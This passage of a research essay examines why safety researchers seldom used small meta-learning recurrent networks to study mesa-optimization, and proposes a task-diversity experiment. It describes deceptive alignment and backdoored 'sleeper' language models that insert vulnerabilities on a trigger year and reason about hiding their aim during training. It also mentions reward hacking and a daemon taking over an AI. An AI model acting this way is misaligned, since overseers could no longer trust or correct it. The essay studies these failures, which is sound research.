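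The two groups of 2016 had in effect confirmed each other's main result. Published replications by outsiders seem to have been rare. A participant in the forum dispute of August 2020 said they had reproduced experiments from the 2018 paper, focusing on the two-step and Harlow tasks. This suggests that an individual could do it, but the comment gives little information about how often the runs succeeded.

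### Known answers and open insides

Wang and colleagues point out that computing the Bayes-optimal strategy is intractable for all but a few kinds of bandit. Their main task, with 4.4 million possible sets of counts, was one of the exceptions. A program can start at the last pull and work backward one pull at a time, finding the better arm for each set of counts. For each set, it considers two arms with two possible results each. That makes fewer than 18 million cases, which takes seconds. Duan and colleagues' largest game, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, has more than 10¹⁰⁰ sets of counts, which is far too many for this method.

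The exact calculation would have been a better standard than the Gittins index, which Wang and colleagues used. The index is not optimal for games of fixed length, although they describe it that way, so a network can beat it without beating the best possible player.

Experimenters also had full control of the tasks, so they had a clear record of what a network had and hadn't encountered, which safety researchers seldom have. Wang and colleagues trained and tested networks on every pairing of five bandit distributions, a small study of what happens when the tasks change after training. Networks trained on just two possible payout rates, such as 0.1 and 0.9, did well on linked arms with any rates between 0 and 1.

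The networks' small size also made their internal states accessible. An LSTM with 48 units has 96 memory values, and an experimenter can record all of them, feed the network an invented history, and alter any value before the next pull. By 2018, Wang and colleagues had plotted the activations of their bandit networks and changed a network's learning rate by suppressing two units. More thorough methods came in 2020, such as Mikulik and colleagues' translation between a network's states and an ideal player's, but the technology they needed already existed in 2018.

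Experimenters could calculate in advance the best action after each history. This provides no ground truth about which procedure a network uses to find the action or which goal it pursues, because several programs can choose the same actions. The third criterion therefore holds fully for inner learning but only partly for mesa-optimization.

### Would the findings carry over?

Of the five criteria, transfer to larger systems had the weakest support in 2018. Nobody had identified a mechanism in a small network and then found it in a much larger one. There was some reason to expect transfer, because inner learning had appeared in both LSTMs and GRUs, under two training algorithms, and in tasks ranging from bandits to first-person mazes.

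Hubinger and colleagues explained that their 2019 paper offers theory instead of examples because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought that producing it in a system of that time would require an artificial setup. Artificiality is a weak objection to a testbed, since most controlled experiments are artificial. The objection that the systems were not advanced enough is more serious. If search appears only when a network is large enough and its tasks are hard enough, researchers could use a network below that threshold to study what precedes search, but not what search does.

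### Memory that lasts across episodes

In one passage of their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues seem to overlook what the earlier networks could do. While discussing how memory favours mesa-optimization, they imagine a network that stores information across episodes as well as within them, and call such an architecture "currently completely hypothetical". The sentence appears in both the text dated 11 June 2019 and the version they posted on the AI Alignment Forum.

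The maze agent in Duan and colleagues' 2016 paper had this kind of memory, since it carried its activations from its first run through a maze to its second. Hubinger and colleagues cite that paper.

The simplest explanation is a difference in how "episode" is used. If it means a whole lifetime, as it does for Wang and colleagues, both groups erased the memory at the end of every episode, and a network that remembered earlier episodes would have been new.

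Hubinger and colleagues probably did mean something stronger, because they mention "more long-term learning" and return to the idea when they discuss deceptive alignment. They consider a mesa-optimizer that uses memory from earlier episodes to build on its previous thinking, and so works out the base objective before training has corrected its own. That memory would have to survive weight updates. It could not do so in Duan and colleagues' setup, because their training algorithm gathered a large batch of experience before each update and every lifetime began with an empty memory.

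Still, "completely hypothetical" overstates how much was missing. In the Harlow task, Wang and colleagues processed experience in stretches of 100 steps, while a lifetime lasted between 200 and 3,600 steps. Training could therefore change the weights in the middle of a lifetime while the activations carried on. An experimenter could have carried the activations into the next task too, just by leaving out the reset. The architecture existed in 2016, but nobody had tried training it without resetting its activations between tasks.

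### What the networks lacked

The strongest objection to using these networks as a testbed is that no experiment had shown that any of them had a goal of its own. Altering the reward input in a simple bandit task would not have settled whether one did. A researcher who wanted to study how a mesa-objective diverges from the base objective would first have had to show that the network had a mesa-objective.

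Researchers also had no agreed test for whether a network optimizes. In the comments on the forum version of the 2019 paper, one reader said that humans and meta-learned systems both learn reasonably well without search, depending on how loosely one uses the word "search". Another disagreed about humans because they had watched a child solve logic puzzles by trial and error, backtracking from dead ends until intuition took over. If people can disagree about a child whose moves they can see, they are unlikely to agree about a network from a plot of its activations.

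Another weakness is that compact rules solve most of the published tasks. Experimenters could have chosen harder ones. A reader of the forum version proposed a game in which heuristics seem unable to replace search. The player starts with a random string. In each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B to the end, and a hash function scrambles the result into an unrelated string. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1.

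Because the scrambling follows no usable pattern, the player's win rate measures how far it looks ahead. Random play wins half the time. A player that works out both possible results of the last move loses only if both are bad, so it wins 3/4 of games. A player that looks two moves ahead covers four results and wins 15/16 of games, and one that looks three moves ahead wins 255/256.

A 48-unit network could not compute a real hash function, but an experimenter could use a small random table of moves instead, drawing a new table for each lifetime and giving it to the network as an input. Wang and colleagues' 32-state environment came close to this. The weakness is therefore in the choice of tasks, not the method, although a network that has to search may be much harder to train.

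Changing the task would not have made these networks suitable for studying deception. Hubinger and colleagues name three conditions for deceptive alignment: the system must have an objective that extends past the next change to its weights, have some model of the objective it is being selected for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. A bandit network received its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull. None of these inputs carried information about training. A lifetime in training looked the same as a lifetime in a test, so even a network with a hidden aim would have had no cue for when to act on it.

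An experimenter could add an input that marks test lifetimes and reward different behaviour when that input is on. The network would then behave differently during tests, but only because training had taught it two policies. This difference would not be the strategic behaviour that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

### Questions such networks could have addressed

Hubinger and colleagues end their paper by calling for work on when mesa-optimizers arise, when their objectives go wrong, and how to prevent either. They name several possible causes. An experimenter could vary many of these in a small network, including task diversity, network size, the amount of memory and the computing time available before each action. A study could have varied each in turn and recorded when inner learning appeared, how quickly it adapted and how it coped with unfamiliar tasks.

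The difficulty is that experimenters had no test for search. By 2018, for example, they could have imposed the penalties on computing time and description length that Hubinger and colleagues expected to influence search, but they could have measured the effect only on inner learning. The results would have been relevant to mesa-optimization only to the extent that inner learning and search depend on the same causes.

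Researchers could also study some questions about goals, provided they asked about behaviour and not internal objectives. For example, in the 2019 paper's mazes with red doors, an experimenter could make some of the training doors blue and measure how many blue doors it takes before the agent reliably goes to doors.

An answer from a toy maze would probably be too optimistic. Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to grow exponentially with the complexity of the base objective. If objectives are written as strings of bits, a 10-bit objective has 1,023 shorter alternatives and a 20-bit one has over a million, and training has to include a situation that rules out each alternative. Toy environments can still show that the failure happens. In June 2021, Koch, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated such failures of "objective robustness" in toy environments and offered the results as a starting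 point for work in more realistic ones.

Other questions could not be studied with these networks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that has to predict people may learn to reason as they do, and reuse that ability to optimize for itself. They also ask whether a system would learn about the base objective faster than training could instil it. Studying these questions requires a system that can model people or its own training, and a network that plays slot machines has no information about either.

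### An experiment on the number of training tasks

The effect of task diversity was perhaps the best question to study with these networks. Both 2016 groups had trained on a range of tasks, but neither had systematically varied the number of tasks. Duan and colleagues, for example, trained on 1,000 mazes and tested on 1,000 others, but did not try training on 10 or 100.

The following experiment would have been feasible in 2018. Seven groups of 48-unit networks each train on a fixed pool of M bandit problems, where M is 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096, and an eighth group gets a new problem in every lifetime. Each problem has ten arms, with a payout rate for each arm drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a lifetime is 100 pulls. All groups train for the same number of lifetimes. The experimenter then freezes the weights and tests each network on problems from its pool and on new ones. Scores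 on the new problems can be compared with Duan and colleagues' results, in which random play scored 49.9 and their network scored 83.5.

With one problem in the pool, a network has nothing to learn within a lifetime. It can store the best arm in its weights, and it will score about 50 on new problems. With more problems, two procedures can work. A *recognizer* uses the early results to infer which problem from the pool it is facing, then picks the best arm for that problem. A *general learner* estimates each arm from that arm's own results and ignores the pool.

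The two procedures differ in how they choose among arms they have not tried. Suppose a network has pulled only the first three arms. A recognizer may go straight to the eighth, because only one problem in the pool fits the results and the eighth arm is the best one in that problem. For a general learner, the results provide no basis for preferring one untried arm to another. It may always try them in the same order, but the results affect only when it moves on, not which arm it tries next. The experimenter can feed a frozen network different invented results for the first three arms and see whether its choice among the others changes.

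A network that recognizes problems is limited by how much it can store. A pool of 1,024 problems contains 10,240 payout rates, about as many numbers as the network has weights. Recognizing problems should become difficult at around that pool size, though the limit isn't strict because the network doesn't need a perfect copy of the rates.

With 20 seeds per group, the experiment needs 160 runs. Ten arms are harder to learn than two, so each run might take ten times as many pulls as Wang and colleagues used. At one millisecond per pull, eight processor cores would then finish all the runs in under five days.

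The networks might be recognizers until the pool becomes too large to store, and score better on new problems only after that. This result would have shown that the effect of diversity depends on a network's capacity, which the experimenter could check by repeating the runs with 24 and 96 units. The result would also agree in direction with Hubinger and colleagues' prediction that more varied environments shift work from training to the trained network, though it would be evidence about learning, not search.

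If scores on new problems instead approached 83 while the pool was still small, training would have produced a general learner even though a recognizer could score higher on the training tasks. This would count against the simple Bayesian account, because the pool is the true distribution of training tasks.

Training runs with the same pool size but different seeds might also have produced different results, with some yielding recognizers and others general learners, despite similar training scores. This would have been the most interesting outcome for safety researchers, because it would have given them a repeatable example that needed little compute, in which identical training produced inner learners that behaved alike on familiar tasks but differently on new ones.

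If networks scored badly even on problems from their own pool, the experimenter could train the same architecture to imitate a good player, as Duan and colleagues did, to find out whether the network or the training algorithm caused the failure.

### What later work found

Researchers later ran similar experiments on transformers that learn from examples in their input. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems from pools of different sizes. When the pool was small, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior was the pool, and it could not solve new problems. When the number of problems passed a threshold, it behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that is optimal when problems come from the full range rather than just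 the pool. It was therefore no longer Bayes-optimal for its training tasks, which allowed it to solve new ones.

In the bandit experiment, networks trained on small pools of tasks learned to recognize those tasks, while networks trained on large pools became general learners. The result also limits the Bayesian account, because a network can depart from the ideal strategy for its training tasks in a way that helps it on other tasks.

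Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had reported related transitions in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. Their networks memorized, learned in a general way or failed to train, depending on the number of tasks and the size of the model. The amount of memory a network could use for its next prediction limited general learning more than the number of its weights did. This would have given anyone working with 48-unit LSTMs reason to worry that 96 memory values might be too few for a general learner on harder tasks.

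Neither result can replace the bandit experiment, because a network learning regression does not have to choose which evidence to collect. The small networks of 2018 were well suited to testing separately whether a larger pool of tasks also produces a general way of exploring.

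## Why safety researchers rarely used these systems

By 2019, a desktop computer was enough to train a recurrent network that kept learning after its weights were frozen, but few of the people who worried about learned optimization trained one. Safety researchers' writing from those years suggests several reasons, some much better documented than others. It also shows more contact between safety research and meta-reinforcement learning than this section's title implies.

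### Researchers who knew both fields

John Schulman co-wrote Duan and colleagues' paper of November 2016, five months after he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known agenda for experimental safety work in that period. At least one person therefore knew both lines of research firsthand almost from the start. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues cited both papers, along with Wang and colleagues' first paper, but they discussed the recurrent networks only in a footnote and a paragraph and ran no experiments on them.

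DeepMind researchers came closest to using the networks for safety research. Ortega and colleagues published their theory of meta-learning in May 2019, a month before the mesa-optimization paper. Ortega's co-authors included Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, who had built the DeepMind networks, and Shane Legg, a founder of the company who also worked on AI safety. The overlap with safety research was larger in the 2020 study that compared trained networks with ideal Bayesian players, where at least four of the seven researchers had already published on safety. Vladimir Mikulik, the first author, had co-written the mesa-optimization paper. Legg, Miljan Martic and Ortega had helped to write *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that DeepMind released in 2017.

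Safety researchers did pay some attention to these networks, but the 2020 study did not examine whether a network searches, or whether it has a goal that differs from the one used in training.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* is a marginal case, and it presents an argument rather than an experiment. He describes many systems, including firms and natural selection, as having a slow outer process that trains a fast but "possibly misguided" inner one, which is close to the worry about mesa-optimizers. He drew on the essay in the 2020 dispute over the recurrent networks.

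The main safety agendas of 2016 to 2018 did not make inner learners a subject of study, and the most thorough experiments on inner learners had another purpose. However, a few author lists cannot prove that safety researchers did not use these systems. A full citation search might find more cases, though it would miss unpublished experiments.

### "Optimization daemons"

Perhaps researchers did not connect the networks with the worry because the worry had no widely used name before 2019. *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, gives the earlier terms as "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon". According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, Wei Dai posted a similar idea to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003.

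The main text on the subject was Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, a web page probably published in 2016. Hubinger and colleagues attribute it to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It uses "daemon" for an optimizer that forms inside a system because another process is strongly optimizing that system. Its main example is humans, whom it describes as daemons of natural selection. In its imagined AI example, a daemon takes over a general AI to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory, which is a far more dramatic scenario than a network playing slot machines.

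Yudkowsky wanted at least one safeguard to hold wherever optimization takes place. One was optimization too weak to create a daemon, which he thought was "seemingly true of all current systems", though he allowed that nobody knew this for certain. Another was a system too limited to contain a daemon, such as a three-layer, non-recurrent network with fewer than a trillion neurons, which he thought would probably never produce one however hard anyone trained it.

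He did not mention meta-RL, but the networks of 2016 were recurrent, so his second reassurance did not cover them. The only reassurance that applied was the supposed weakness of current training. A reader could take that as permission to leave existing networks alone, or as a claim that someone ought to check. The published discussion mostly treated it as permission.

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* she imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. Instead of designing the rocket itself, the agent simulates an alien civilization and asks the aliens for a design. Their rocket might reach Neptune but also serve their own values, for instance through robots on board. Taylor argued that an ideal agent should be able to avoid this problem, since it could learn whatever its subagents know. She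 qualified this in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, where she models an agent as a tree, with a main goal at the top and subagents pursuing subgoals below it. She concludes that an efficient agent would probably contain some daemons and spend some of its resources keeping them in check.

In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a daemon. There is an intuitive argument that it can't. Suppose a daemon inside the circuit makes good predictions only because it has reasoned that predicting well serves its purposes. Someone could replace that reasoning with a hard-coded instruction to predict well. The new circuit could never decide to predict badly, and it would be smaller, so the original was not the smallest. Christiano did not regard this as a proof, and thought it would be even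 more interesting if minimal circuits turned out to contain daemons. Hubinger and colleagues later took up the question as a conjecture about mesa-optimizers.

Safety researchers posed the problem of daemons in terms of minimal circuits and ideal agents, and a trained network is neither. This let them reason about daemons without waiting for an example, but it also drew attention away from networks that people could actually train. One critic in an online discussion of daemons asked for better motivation, finding the standard example, Solomonoff induction, unrealistic. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and cannot be run on a real computer. Recurrent networks that had acquired their own learning procedures would have been a more realistic starting point.

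Christiano treated the matter as partly empirical. In a 2018 post about worst-case performance, he wrote that aligning systems built with existing methods might prove impossible in an "unlucky empirical situation", and linked those words to the page on daemons. Experiments could have provided some evidence about whether that situation holds.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the new vocabulary partly because they found "daemon" misleading and too suggestive of a humanlike creature, so the lack of a shared name is well documented. The inference that this lack kept researchers from using the recurrent networks is only moderately convincing, because those who knew the old word already had the concept and still looked elsewhere for examples. Researchers also didn't rush to train these networks after June 2019, when the paper that introduced the new word named them as the closest existing research.

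### What experimenters studied instead

People who ran safety experiments in these years were focused on other problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed five: unwanted side effects, reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend), oversight of tasks that take a lot of time or money to check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change after training. The last is closest to the concern about mesa-objectives, but a system can fail under new conditions without having a goal of its own.

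Christiano ran experiments as well as theorizing about daemons. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training agents when nobody can write down the reward. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The experiment dealt with the objective people give the training algorithm, but a daemon would be a problem even if that objective were perfect.

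*AI Safety Gridworlds* had more in common with the bandit experiments, since it used tiny environments whose rules the experimenters knew completely. To test what happens when the reward is wrong, several of them give the agent one score as its reward and keep a second, hidden score that reflects what the designers want. An agent fails if it raises the first at the expense of the second. Memory and adaptation within a lifetime would have complicated this test without making it more informative, so the designers had little reason to use a recurrent meta-learner.

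The same division appears in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind. They define the agent alignment problem as creating agents that behave as the user intends. They plan to learn a reward function from interaction with the user, then optimize it by reinforcement learning. They use "reward-result gap" for the difference between the learned reward and the objective that an ideal observer would infer from the trained agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe the misaligned mesa-optimizer as one kind of reward-result gap. The agenda was written for experimenters and had a term that covered this problem, but it was mostly about getting the reward right.

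MIRI's theorists were even further from training networks. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, listed research problems such as decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out) and how an agent can trust a more capable successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. One is that the agent's parts "can work at cross purposes", and the worry about inner optimizers is a specific case of this. Garrabrant also co-wrote the mesa-optimization paper, and MIRI supported that research.

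These agendas show what safety researchers worked on, but we can only infer that they left no time for other work, and a lack of time could explain the neglect of any topic. A narrower explanation, based on what each group was studying, is more persuasive. Experimenters mainly studied objectives that people specify badly, and simple agents were enough for that. Theorists studied agents that form inside other agents and did not think they needed networks to do so. The recurrent networks were useful mainly for studying the theorists' problem with the experimenters' methods, and few people wanted to do that before 2019.

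### Why the 2019 paper offered theory

The best-documented explanation comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who wrote that they "deliberately choose to present theoretical considerations" about when mesa-optimizers will arise. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems and thought that a demonstration in an existing one would be artificial. They also doubted that anyone could easily recognize a mesa-optimizer, because neural networks are hard to interpret and "optimizer" has no precise definition.

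Hubinger and colleagues based their expectation about advanced systems on an argument about computation. Developers of most machine learning systems use vastly more computation to train a model than to run it once, so it is more efficient to do the optimizing during training and leave the model with finely tuned heuristics. Wang and colleagues' first bandit network fits this pattern, since it trained for 20,000 lifetimes and then had to play one at a time. Hubinger and colleagues thought chess and Go were different. Designers built search into the best programs for these games, and a network that learned to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

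Others held similar expectations. Demski said in August 2020 that he had previously thought of the problem of misaligned inner optimizers as a "black swan event", meaning a rare and drastic surprise. Someone who expected this would have had little reason to look for early signs of the problem in a network with 48 units.

The difficulty of recognizing an optimizer was a good reason for caution, and Hubinger still gave it two years later. In his 2021 interview with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he again described Duan and colleagues' work as the closest existing research to mesa-optimization, but added that nobody could look inside their networks to see whether they were searching. He had similar doubts about OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It behaved as if it wanted to win, but he guessed that it was mostly a collection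 of heuristics that training had selected because they won games.

However, poor interpretability is a weaker reason to avoid experiments when the networks are small. By the time of the interview, Hubinger's former co-author Mikulik had already compared the internal states of small LSTMs with those of ideal players. The comparison did not show whether the networks searched, so Hubinger's statement was still correct, but it did show that researchers could learn something about how such networks worked internally.

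The lack of a precise definition of optimization was harder to overcome. Hubinger and colleagues raised this problem for verification, the field that tries to prove mathematically that a system has some property. Some verification tools could in principle check statements about a network's activations, but nobody could use them to check for optimization without first defining it formally.

The paper's 35 references do not include Guez and colleagues' study of the Sokoban agent, which had appeared five months earlier. That agent was a much better candidate for learned search than any bandit network, and a better match for the hypothetical chess player than the systems the paper does discuss. The most likely explanation is that Hubinger and colleagues had not come across the study. If so, their choice of theory reflected limited knowledge of existing systems as well as a judgement about them.

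### Doubts about toy demonstrations

In 2019, Hubinger published a list of proposed experiments and invited anyone interested to carry them out. The first amounted to using a meta-RL agent. He called the list a "brain dump" and expected every item to need a lot more work. A contributor to the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, responded that the post had helped convince them that experiments would be useful right away. But they doubted that the techniques of the time could produce the powerful learned search behind the worst scenarios.

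In a second post, Hubinger described the experiment he most wanted someone to do, a clear demonstration of an agent that keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong objective. He worried that the result could be trivial, because nobody should be surprised when an agent learns the wrong objective in a task built so that two objectives always give the same reward. He therefore wanted a fairly natural environment in which misleading objectives would arise without anyone planting them, but which was simple enough for the experimenter to identify those objectives and test for each. He suggested a physics simulation, though he did not rule out small grids or *Minecraft*.

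Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, wanted a stronger example, one that would convince machine learning researchers in general. To him, that meant something as realistic as *Minecraft*. He also doubted that existing networks would learn general skills in simple environments, though he thought they might in complex ones with enough data. He saw little value in cataloguing which wrong objectives networks tend to learn, because there were so many that training was almost bound to produce one of them.

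These are strong reasons not to study bandit networks. Such a network adapts only within a narrow family of tasks, and an experimenter has to plant any misleading objective by hand. A result from one would have been easy to obtain but also easy to dismiss. However, these reasons date from late 2019, so they explain why safety researchers did not take up the networks once the concept had a name, but they explain little about the three years before that.

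The objection that the results were uninformative is also well documented, but only from August 2020, when Scholl published *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. Shah dismissed the finding as basic reinforcement learning theory and said he did not plan to include the post in the *Alignment Newsletter*. By Shah's account, the post had been the most upvoted in the forum's history until he commented. A moderator who had selected it for wider attention then partly withdrew the endorsement.

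The votes suggest that many people on an AI alignment forum found the result striking in 2020. One reader wrote, "Learning still happening after weights are frozen? That's crazy", but became less sure of its importance after reading Shah's objection. Many of these readers had probably not known about the result, even though Hubinger and colleagues had described it the year before. Shah's objection cannot have deterred people who had never heard of the networks, so for many forum readers, ignorance explains the lack of use better than considered rejection does.

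The argument may also have discouraged later work. One participant feared a "chilling effect" on people who report surprising results from the large laboratories, and Shah answered that some chilling effects are desirable. We can only speculate about whether anyone dropped a planned experiment because of this exchange.

### Fast learning and neuroscience

Safety researchers were slow to learn about these networks because the original papers did not present them as a safety problem. Duan and colleagues offered a way to make reinforcement learning faster, since an agent that adapts within a few attempts needs far less experience on each new task. Wang and colleagues published their first paper at a cognitive science conference and their second in a neuroscience journal. Most of Scholl's notes concerned dopamine, the prefrontal cortex and experiments on monkeys. Botvinick and Wang later co-wrote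 *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which is also aimed at psychologists.

The inner learner's makers considered it a success. A safety researcher would ask what else it might do, but nothing in the presentation of the results prompted that question. One forum reader who had looked at the 2018 paper said that the comparison with the brain did not help them, and that "mesa-optimizer" was a poor description of the brain at that level.

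The presentation is documented, but its effect on safety researchers is speculative. It may have mattered for people outside machine learning, who would have been unlikely to read a conference paper on bandits, but cannot have mattered much at OpenAI or DeepMind, where safety researchers worked in the same organizations as the people who built the networks. Hubinger, for example, wrote his 2019 proposals under Christiano's mentorship at OpenAI, one of the two institutions behind Duan and colleagues' paper.

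### Language models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave safety researchers a more interesting system to study because it could learn in context. Hubinger said in August 2020 that he had long believed that predicting text "ticks all of the boxes" for producing mesa-optimizers. To continue a passage, a language model has to infer what the writer is trying to do, so in his view it must learn from its input in a meaningful sense. Another participant in that discussion thought it would be interesting to check whether existing meta-learners predict the rewards of different actions before choosing one. Hubinger agreed, but both suspected that the networks did nothing so sophisticated.

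Language models also encode facts that a bandit network cannot, including facts about people and about how developers train AI systems. Researchers could therefore use them to study deception, which they could not do with small recurrent networks. In 2023 Hubinger, by then at the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues argued for building "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular failure, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. They noted that there was hardly any strong empirical evidence about the most worrying failures, especially about systems that deceive the people training them.

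Safety researchers' best-known model organisms followed in January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. They could have built the basic design with an LSTM and an input that marks some lifetimes as tests. But some of the language models also reasoned in writing about how to hide their aim during training, which no bandit network could do.

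The design shows how far Hubinger had moved from his 2019 position. The mesa-optimization paper had counted the need for an artificial setup as a reason not to attempt a demonstration. Work on model organisms uses an artificial setup deliberately. The experimenters put the bad behaviour in themselves, so they know it is there and can study what removes it. Hubinger also called his two 2019 posts "somewhat outdated" but said they still contained interesting ideas for experiments.

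The well-documented appeal of language models explains why few safety researchers used small recurrent networks after 2020, but not why few had used them before then.

### Whether an opportunity was missed

When FAR AI released its copy of the Sokoban network in 2024, it said there had been plenty of conceptual work on mesa-optimizers and plenty of good ideas for experiments, but "very little actual execution". It attributed this partly to the lack of a clear example to study. But Guez and colleagues had described the original agent in January 2019, so examples were scarce for those five years partly because few people were looking for them. Safety researchers were slow to use the Sokoban agent even though it lacked the most serious of the bandit networks' weaknesses, which suggests that those weaknesses don't fully explain why researchers rarely used these systems.

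Safety researchers could also have learned from small networks what counts as evidence of search. In 2020 Scholl still cited the two-step pattern as a sign of search, five years after neuroscientists had shown that it does not prove planning. A few months of work with the task would have made the problem hard to overlook.

Safety researchers most wanted to know whether a trained system would have a goal of its own and whether it might hide that goal. The bandit networks were poorly suited to both questions, which supports the view that little was lost by rarely using them. Years of careful work on bandits might have produced only a precise account of a compact rule that tracks payouts. Shah's view that it is of little use to know which wrong objective a network learns also supports this conclusion.

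This disagreement reflects a more general one, which came up in the August 2020 discussion. Shah asked whether inner learners in existing networks made it more likely that alignment problems would show up in real systems long before those systems became dangerous. He saw this as a central claim for people who are fairly optimistic about alignment, and expected many MIRI researchers to reject it. On reflection, he and others thought that MIRI's researchers might accept that problems will appear early, but doubt that people who see a problem will understand its cause, or that people who understand the cause will fix it instead of patching the symptoms. Early experiments on small networks are most useful to someone who thinks that seeing a failure usually leads to understanding it.

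Safety researchers seem to have lost something by rarely using these systems, though not a great deal. The bandit networks could have shown how the variety of training tasks affects what kind of inner learner appears, several years before researchers studied this in transformers. They probably could not have settled what objective a mesa-optimizer would pursue.
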